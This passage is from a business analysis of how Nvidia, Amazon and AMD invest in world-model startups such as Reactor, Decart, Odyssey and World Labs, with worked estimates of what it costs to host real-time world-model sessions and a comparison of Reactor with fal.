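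An investment gives Nvidia a way to influence those decisions. For example, its engineers could help Reactor tune new models for Nvidia's chips first. The only public hint of such an arrangement is Reactor's promise to publish results on named Nvidia hardware by the end of December, which it might have done without the investment.

### The same startups, three chipmakers

Reactor's position between two chipmakers is common among world-model companies:

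| Company | Nvidia | Amazon | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Investor | Preferred cloud; reportedly supplies Trainium | No known link |
| Decart | Investor | Supplies Trainium; has agreed to buy its software | No known link |
| Odyssey | Investor, though reports differ on the latest round | Investor, preferred cloud, supplies Trainium | Investor |
| World Labs | Earlier investor | No known link | Owner since November |

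Decart, an Israeli company, makes models that generate or alter live video. Nvidia joined its $300 million funding round in May at a $4 billion valuation, although Decart already used Amazon's chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Decart Raises $300M With NVIDIA Backing for Real-Time World Models*.

Six months later, on November 23, Amazon signed an agreement to buy Decart's software for Trainium. GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) links this to a test in which Decart says it cut the processing time for live video on Trainium from 40 milliseconds to 10. A camera that sends 30 frames a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so the old version couldn't keep up and the new one can do so easily. (The figure covers only one stage of the work, so users would wait longer than 10 milliseconds.)

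Nvidia was a shareholder in Decart, and Decart's software still helped a rival chip, which suggests that a stake doesn't give Nvidia much control. Decart's work could also hurt Reactor, because Amazon may soon be able to offer other Trainium customers some of the speed that Reactor sells.

### Did Nvidia back Odyssey again?

The startup Odyssey raised $310 million in June at a valuation of $1.45 billion. According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia had invested in the previous round but not in this one, while AMD invested and Odyssey chose Amazon's chips. Nexithon presents this as a warning to Nvidia that a startup it has invested in can still choose another supplier.

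But The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026), carrying a Financial Times report, lists the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD among the participants. It also quotes Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, on the company's technology and costs. It is the stronger source, so Nvidia very probably did take part.

If so, Nvidia invested in Odyssey in the same round in which Odyssey made AWS its preferred cloud provider and agreed to use Amazon's latest chips. As with Decart and Reactor, Nvidia seems willing to fund a company that uses a competitor's chips, perhaps because staying out would leave the competitor with even more influence. Odyssey's tools were also still running on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips in June.

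Amazon has since advertised Odyssey's results on Trainium. Odyssey used 80 percent of the chip's theoretical peak speed during training, where Amazon considers 40 to 50 percent a good result. This is impressive engineering, but it doesn't make Trainium the faster chip. Amazon gives the peak speed of 144 Trainium3 chips as 362 petaflops, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. One chip at 80 percent therefore manages

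362 ÷ 144 × 0.8 = 2.0 petaflops

Nvidia's B200 peaks at about 4.5 petaflops for the same kind of low-precision arithmetic, so it would do the same amount of work at only 45 percent of that peak. The better choice then depends on what each chip costs to rent. The result also comes from training, whereas Reactor's business is inference.

Amazon is now targeting inference more directly with Trainium3SR, a version with more on-chip memory that it launched on December 1 (The Korea Times, *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference*, 2026). When a large model runs, fetching it from slower external memory can take up much of the time, and a group of these chips can avoid this by holding the whole model on-chip. It isn't clear yet how much Reactor would gain, because Amazon has mostly talked about language models, and a live world model also needs memory for each user's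 key-value cache.

### AMD bought a whole company

AMD has gone furthest, agreeing on September 28 to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in stock. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports that the deal closed on November 13 for 14,978,322 new AMD shares, worth about $8.0 billion that day. AMD hasn't explained the difference. The agreement tied the number of shares to their average price over the ten trading days before closing, so a closing price about 2 percent below that average would account for it.

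Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirms that Fei-Fei Li has become AMD's chief scientist and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su. Nvidia had also invested in World Labs. If Nvidia still held its stake in November, AMD paid for that stake in AMD shares, which would make Nvidia a very small shareholder in its closest rival.

AMD has been unusually open about its reasons for buying World Labs. Su told Bloomberg that a company builds better systems the more it understands "end to end", according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Bolsters AI Vision With $8.2B Acquisition Of Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs*. Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Dips Overnight After $8.2B World Labs Deal* reports that Vamsi Boppana, who runs AMD's AI work, expects the team's experience of developing models to guide the design of AMD's future hardware and software. AMD doesn't intend to compete with its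 customers' most advanced models, and World Labs' products will continue to run on other companies' chips.

Amazon has a similar interest in Odyssey. Ron Diamant, who oversees Trainium, told the Financial Times that Odyssey's input would help develop the chip.

Chip design takes years, so a chipmaker has to guess now what live world models will need in 2029. Nvidia can study this with its own models, but unlike Reactor, it can't easily see how thousands of outside users behave, such as how long they stay and how often they pause. Both of Nvidia's rivals value this kind of information, so Nvidia probably does too, although nobody has said that Reactor will share any.

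A small stake can also come before a purchase. AMD had worked with World Labs on its chips since 2025, and in March its venture arm explained why it had bought a stake in the company (AMD, *Investing in World Labs*, 2026). Six months later, AMD agreed to buy World Labs. Nvidia is in early talks to buy Reflection AI, a developer of open models, or add to its $800 million stake (Constantin, *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, 2026). It has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers download Cosmos, for $13 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans to buy Reactor, but an early investment would help it know the company better if it ever wanted to buy it.

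### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

Nvidia often invests in companies that then spend heavily on its chips. Critics call this circular financing, because some of Nvidia's money comes back to it as revenue and makes demand look stronger than it is. Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory with no product, is a recent example. It says Nvidia's investment will let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

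Suppose Nvidia invests $2 billion in a startup, which spends all of it on Nvidia's chips, and that these cost Nvidia $0.5 billion to make. Nvidia's cash changes by

−2.0 + 2.0 − 0.5 = −$0.5 billion

Nvidia now reports $2 billion in sales and $1.5 billion in profit on them, before other costs, and also owns part of the startup. In effect, it has paid $0.5 billion in manufacturing costs for a $2 billion stake. If the startup does well, this is an excellent deal. If the startup fails, Nvidia has to write off the stake, which turns the $1.5 billion profit into a $0.5 billion loss, and it also loses a customer.

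In practice the circle is rarely this complete. When Nvidia made an undisclosed "significant investment" in Thinking Machines Lab in March, the startup agreed to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. If Nvidia invested $2 billion, to keep the same invented figure, that would cover at most

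2 ÷ 50 = 4 percent

of the cost. Somebody else has to provide the other 96 percent, and most of those investors and lenders will want to know whether the startup can earn it back. On the other hand, Nvidia's backing may be part of what persuades them.

Nvidia answered the criticism in a memo to financial analysts in November 2025. It said that its investments were small compared with its revenue, that it didn't rely on lending customers money to buy its chips, and that the companies it backed earned most of their revenue from outside customers. The last point is the best defence, because a startup with real customers can pay for its chips without Nvidia's money. The first is weaker now, because Nvidia has since put about $30 billion into OpenAI alone, according to The Tech Portal's *Nvidia invests in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

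### Does the criticism apply to Reactor?

It hardly applies to Reactor as a matter of accounting. Reactor raised about $15 million between its two funding announcements, and Nvidia provided an unknown part of it. The OpenAI investment is 2,000 times that total, and the Reflection AI stake is more than 50 times. Even if Reactor spent all the money on renting Nvidia's chips, the effect on Nvidia's results would be too small to notice.

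Reactor won't spend all of the money on computing with Nvidia's chips. Some of it is for staff and robots, and some of the computing may run on Trainium, Amazon's rival chip, in which case Nvidia's investment would help pay Amazon. The Thinking Machines deal looks circular because it includes a commitment to buy Nvidia's hardware, but neither Nvidia nor Reactor has announced such a commitment for Reactor.

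A smaller concern is that Nvidia's investment might influence Reactor's choice of chips even without a contract. Reactor tells customers that it will run their models fast and cheaply, so they need it to choose chips on merit. A few million dollars and some help from Nvidia's engineers could matter a great deal to a company with $74 million in total funding. There is no sign so far that this has swayed Reactor, and its relationship with AWS gives it a reason not to favor Nvidia. Customers could check by asking Reactor to run the same model on both chips and show them the speed and price.

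## Can an independent host of world models make money?

A hosting platform makes money on live sessions only if customers pay more than the chips cost, including the hours when the chips sit idle. At a Helios price in Reactor's developer guide, Reactor would have to keep a rented H100 in paid use for about 55 percent of all hours to cover the rent. That is possible but not easy, and at least one larger hosting company has begun to sell almost the same service.

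### What does an hour of use cost?

In June, running Odyssey's tools cost $2 to $4 per person per hour on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, according to Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, in the article carried by The Irish Times. That figure excludes training the model.

Anyone can make a similar estimate from the price of renting chips:

cost per session-hour = *P* × *C* ÷ (*S* × *U*)

Here *P* is the hourly price of one chip, and *C* is the number of chips that run the model together. *S* is the number of sessions those chips can run at once, and *U* is the average share of that capacity in use.

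Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, offered H200s from $4.22 an hour in August. If each chip runs two sessions and 80 percent of the places are in use, the cost is

4.22 × 1 ÷ (2 × 0.8) = $2.64

which is within Cameron's range. With only one session per chip it would be $5.28. Odyssey therefore probably fits about two people on an H200, or pays much less for its chips than Spheron's public price.

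B200s are faster but cost more. Together AI, a cloud company, charges $9 an hour for one in its service for training models. That is a promotional price that runs until December 14, and the list price is $11. At $9, a B200 has to run three sessions to bring the cost below $4. Renting one without the training software may be cheaper.

Costs rise quickly when a model needs several chips. Nvidia's example of serving LingBot live, mentioned earlier, uses four. If these were H100s at Spheron's price of $3.38, and they ran one session at a time, the cost would be

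3.38 × 4 ÷ (1 × 0.8) = $16.90

These figures cover only the chips. A host also has to pay its engineers and network bills and, for some models, give the developer a share of the revenue.

### What does Reactor charge?

Reactor sells credits in advance, at 10,000 to the dollar. An example in its pricing guide has Helios at 17 credits a second, which comes to

17 ÷ 10,000 × 3,600 = $6.12 an hour

This price may not be current. Reactor's pricing guide dates from May, when the company warned that prices could change during the platform's beta.

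Suppose that Reactor rents an H100 at Spheron's price and runs one Helios session on it at a time. To cover the rent, it needs to keep the chip in paid use for

3.38 ÷ 6.12 = 55 percent

of the time. On an H200, the figure is 69 percent. On a B200 at $9 an hour, Reactor would lose money even if the chip were never idle, unless it could fit in a second session.

According to Gaga AI's figures, Helios runs slightly too slowly on a single H100 for smooth playback at 24 frames a second. If Reactor's engineers can speed it up enough to stay on the cheaper chip, the company could turn a loss into a profit. Reactor probably also pays less for its reserved chips than Spheron's on-demand price, but it has to pay for them even when nobody uses them.

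Keeping a chip busy more than half the time is hard because people sleep. Imagine a chip that is in use 90 percent of the time for eight busy hours a day, and 20 percent of the time for the other sixteen. It earns money for

8 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.2 = 10.4 hours a day

or 43 percent of the time. Reactor would take in $63.65 and pay $81.12 in rent, so it would lose $17.47 a day on each chip.

With a slow model such as Helios, Reactor could fill the quiet hours with users from another continent, because the network adds little to a delay of more than a second. It can't do this with a fast game, but it could sell the empty hours for robot tests that have no deadline. Even at $2.07 an hour, Spheron's price for "spot" H100s, which are cheaper because the provider can take them back, nine hours of testing would bring in $18.63 and turn the daily loss into a profit of $1.16.

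Reactor's billing rules make customers pay for some of the waste. A customer pays nothing while Reactor is finding a chip, but once the session is ready, the charge runs until the session ends, even if the user has gone to make coffee. If users are idle for a fifth of their sessions, each hour of active use costs

6.12 ÷ 0.8 = $7.65

Reactor advises its customers to disconnect idle users. When Reactor has spare chips, it has little financial reason to adopt scheduling methods that automatically release an idle user's chip, at least until a competitor does so and charges less.

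The public price seems meant for trials and small applications. Customers can buy at most $1,000 of credits at a time. A game with 1,000 people playing at once would use $6,120 of credits an hour, so its developer would have to buy more about every ten minutes. A developer of that size would presumably negotiate a separate contract.

### Who can afford $6 an hour?

Whether $6.12 is expensive depends on how many people share a session and what they would otherwise have to pay for:

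| Use | Calculation at $6.12 an hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a game for 20 hours a month | 20 × 6.12 | $122 a month per player |
| Planning film scenes for an eight-hour day | 8 × 6.12 | $49 a day |
| A livestream with 10,000 viewers | 6.12 ÷ 10,000 | 0.06 cents an hour per viewer |
| RoboWorld's 4,186 robot tests | 100 × 6.12 ÷ 4,186 | 15 cents per test |

A free game can't afford these prices. Even at $2 an hour, the low end of Odyssey's range, advertising would have to bring in $2 for every hour each player spends in the game. A $15 monthly subscription would cover seven and a half hours of play a month at that price, and less than two and a half at Reactor's.

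The livestream is a much better business. When viewers vote on what happens next, as in one of the uses that Ahres described, they all watch the same session. The developer still has to pay to send the video to 10,000 people, as the operator of any other livestream with that audience would.

For the robot tests, the table uses the 100 hours of H100 time that Jeon and colleagues reported. The obvious comparison is with a person running the same tests on a real robot. If each test takes 30 seconds, resetting the objects takes another minute, and the person earns $30 an hour, the wages alone come to

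4,186 × 90 ÷ 3,600 × 30 = $3,140

or 75 cents per test. The generated tests would cost $612 in total, about a fifth as much. The developer would still have to pay for the judge and for enough real trials to check the results, but there is plenty of room for the host to make a profit.

However, tests like these don't need a fast response, so a robotics company can rent spot H100s at $2.07 an hour and run all 4,186 for $207.

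Collecting demonstrations does need a fast response, and $6 an hour adds little to the cost of employing the person who steers the generated arm. But Wang and colleagues' models were small enough to respond quickly without a cloud service.

### Would other chips make sessions cheaper?

Amazon says that Decart runs live video four times as fast on its Trainium3 chips, "at half the cost of GPUs" (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells). Amazon doesn't say which GPU it compared, or what costs half as much.

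If it means that each hour of generated video costs half as much, a session that costs $4 on Nvidia's chips would cost $2 on Trainium. If it means that renting the chip costs half as much, and the chip also produces four times as many frames, the saving could be much larger:

4 ÷ 2 ÷ 4 = $0.50

The first reading is more natural. Even then, the saving would matter a lot to a host like Reactor, because halving the rent on an H100 would lower the share of paid hours it needs from 55 percent to 28 percent. But Amazon sells Trainium, and Decart now has an agreement to sell Amazon its software for the chip, so neither is neutral.

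Amazon also says that Odyssey gets nearly twice as much useful computing per dollar from Trainium3 as companies get from typical infrastructure. This claim seems to come from dividing Odyssey's 80 percent of peak speed, mentioned earlier, by a typical 45 percent:

80 ÷ 45 = 1.8

But the calculation works only if both chips offer the same peak speed for the same money.

Odyssey's result is also about training, so it doesn't show what a live session would cost. In training, developers can feed a chip large amounts of recorded video at once and keep it busy for weeks. A live session gives the chip one small piece of work at a time, and the next piece depends on what the user does. In the study of speculative sampling described earlier, chips were idle most of the time. Cameron's $2 to $4 is the better guide to the cost of live use, but it is for Nvidia's chips.

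### Model developers that do their own hosting

Reactor can't earn anything from a model whose developer keeps it. Google has Genie 3, and Decart and Odyssey also run their own models.

Odyssey shows that a model developer can manage without a specialist host. It rents chips from Crusoe, a general cloud provider, and used them to launch its Explorer application to hundreds of thousands of users, according to Crusoe (2026). Cameron praises Crusoe for providing what Odyssey needs "to serve a real-time model". Odyssey built the rest of its system itself, using Crusoe's software for managing large groups of machines.

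Odyssey chose Crusoe partly because other cloud providers wanted rigid contracts lasting several years. With Crusoe, it rented extra chips only when it needed them. Reserving enough chips for its busiest moments would have made its infrastructure costs up to 4.4 times as high. That comparison covers training and data processing, and doesn't show whether Crusoe can run a live session for less than Reactor can.

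Robotics companies can also go straight to a cloud provider. AWS describes a project that adapted DreamZero, a world action model, on a single rented server with eight B200s. The project then tested the model in the Genie Sim 3.0 simulator and measured its speed on different types of rented machine. These steps cover much of what a robotics customer might want from Reactor.

Some model developers use outside hosts. Overworld pays Reactor, and Runway offers Reactor as one way to run Praxis-1. A small team of researchers may prefer to work on the next model rather than keep live sessions running at all hours.

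A developer can also use a host mainly to find customers. In August, the hosting company fal offered Happy Oyster, a world model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to fal's *Happy Oyster*. Customers paid fal, which authorized each session, but the video went straight from Alibaba's system to the user's browser, according to fal's instructions. By early November, fal no longer supported the model.

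Reactor also lists Happy Oyster. In TanStack's instructions for using it on Reactor, customers create a "world" and start a "travel", the same terms that fal used. Reactor may therefore be reselling access to Alibaba's system rather than running the model on its own chips. If so, Happy Oyster lengthens Reactor's list of models but makes little use of its engineering, and Alibaba could also end the arrangement.

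### A larger host with almost the same service

In May, Reactor said that no platform existed to run real-time world models in production, but that is no longer true. fal's *Infrastructure for world models* advertises a service that closely resembles Reactor's product, in which developers write a program in Python, fal runs it on up to about a thousand chips, and users connect over WebRTC.

fal's latency claims are also similar to Reactor's. It promises less than 50 milliseconds "end to end" and reports a typical frame latency of 36 milliseconds, with 99 percent of frames taking no more than 48. The 99 percent figure makes this more informative than Reactor's single number, but neither company says where its measurement starts and ends.

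Customers can learn little from the delivery time of each frame about how soon a new prompt will change the video. *What is MiniMax H3 Max Director & How To Use It?* (Ozuysal, 2026) explains that this fal product generates video with sound in ten-second chunks. A new prompt affects only chunks that the model hasn't generated yet, so a user may wait many seconds for a change even if every finished frame arrives in 36 milliseconds.

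The two companies' public prices are surprisingly far apart:

| | Helios on Reactor | H3 Max Director on fal |
|---|---|---|
| Price per second | $0.0017 | $0.08 |
| Price per hour | $6.12 | $288 |
| A visitor who leaves after 15 seconds | 2.6 cents | $4.80 |

(fal charges for at least a minute, and normally ends a session after two, so nobody is likely to pay for a full hour.)

The table compares different models, so it doesn't show that Reactor is 47 times better value. fal's model generates sound and may need far more computing, since each session takes up a whole machine. Ozuysal doesn't say how many chips that machine has. If it has eight B200s at $9 an hour each, it would cost $72 an hour, which fal could cover by having customers pay for a quarter of the machine's time. Either fal expects its machines to stand idle a lot, or it thinks customers will pay well for a better picture, which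 would be good news for Reactor.

fal has several things that Reactor lacks. It names Adobe, Canva and Shopify as customers of the system it already runs, and it offers more than a thousand production models. Its sales staff help model developers sell to large companies, in return for a share of the revenue. The software for H3 Max Director also sends application builders a message when generation falls behind playback, with the number of seconds it is late. Reactor's published statistics cover the connection but not the model's response time.

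Reactor seems to have more live models than fal. TanStack's toolkit for application builders supports eight on Reactor and one on fal. Reactor also says Helios produces an endless stream, which suits a long livestream better than fal's two-minute limit. Reactor reportedly has experience with Trainium, while fal's software supports Nvidia's chips and will later support AMD's.

Switching between the two hosts takes an application builder little work. In TanStack's *Live Generation*, the server code is the same for both hosts, and only the browser code differs. A model developer would have to do more, because its program has to fit the host's software and may need retuning. Even so, a builder whose model is available on both hosts could move to the cheaper one within days, which limits how much either can charge.

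### Free software on rented chips

The other option is to rent chips and run the model with free software, such as SGLang or Nvidia's FlashDreams. The developer then controls the model version, chunk size and number of denoising steps. A robotics company could repeat its tests exactly and keep its recordings and models inside its own network.

Reactor saves developers from building everything around the model, such as the system that finds a free chip near each user. It also advertises access to thousands of chips on demand, although Nexithon Technologies put the number Reactor has reserved in the hundreds. Reactor would presumably have to get the rest from cloud providers at short notice, which usually costs more.

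To see when a customer should leave Reactor, take a studio that runs Helios on its own rented H100s and keeps them 80 percent full. Each session-hour costs

3.38 ÷ 0.8 = $4.23

so the studio saves $1.89 compared with Reactor's price. If it needs five engineers to keep the service running, at $200,000 a year each, it has to save $1 million a year to pay them:

1,000,000 ÷ 1.89 ≈ 529,000 session-hours

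This is about 60 sessions running day and night. A small studio would never reach that number, but it would be modest for a successful game. Reactor would therefore risk losing customers just as they became valuable, unless it gave them large discounts.

An independent host's best defence is that many customers can share the same chips. Suppose a game needs 50 chips in the evening and 10 at other times, while an advertising company needs 50 during office hours and 10 at other times. If each rented its own chips, they would need 100 between them. A host could serve both with 60, because they are never busy at the same time.

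The studio in the example may not be able to keep its chips 80 percent full on its own. If it managed only the earlier 43 percent, a session-hour would cost it $7.80, and Reactor would be cheaper however many players the game had. But Reactor's advantage depends on having many different customers, which fal already has. The advantage also shrinks if most of Reactor's customers make entertainment that people use in the evening.

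### When would Reactor win?

Reactor has the best chance of making money in a market with many good open models, none of which stays ahead for long. Each new model would need tuning for several kinds of chip, and few application builders would want to repeat that work every two months. Nvidia, Robbyant and others have already released enough models to make such a market plausible. If the models also remain hard to run, a specialist could keep a lead in speed and cost, and sell the same work to hundreds of customers.

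Reactor could struggle to make money if the best model belongs to a company such as Google. Application builders would then go to Google for it, leaving Reactor with the second-best models and customers who mostly want a low price. Reactor can't do much about this except offer model developers good enough terms that they let it host their models.

General hosts are the more immediate threat because they already compete with Reactor. fal has the customers, and it can afford to earn little from world models while it makes money elsewhere. Reactor needs to be clearly faster or cheaper on the same model, and it has not yet published results showing that it is.

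Hosts could lose some customers to smaller models. If a game runs on the player's own graphics card, the developer pays nothing for chips, so no host can beat that price. Vidu S1 already generates live characters this way.

But people may want better pictures as fast as the models improve. World Labs estimates that an interactive 4K video at 60 frames a second would require more than 100,000 tokens a second with an ordinary video model. The version of Wan described earlier, at 832 by 480 pixels and 24 frames a second, needs

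1,560 × 24 ÷ 4 = 9,360 tokens a second

so the 4K video would need about eleven times as many. To remember a full hour of it, the model would have to keep track of

100,000 × 3,600 = 360 million tokens

which World Labs considers out of reach for current designs. Consumer cards won't manage this soon, so there should be a market for high-quality worlds in the cloud for some years. Games that can make do with a simpler picture are likely to move to players' own machines first, and these are also the games that can least afford $6 an hour.
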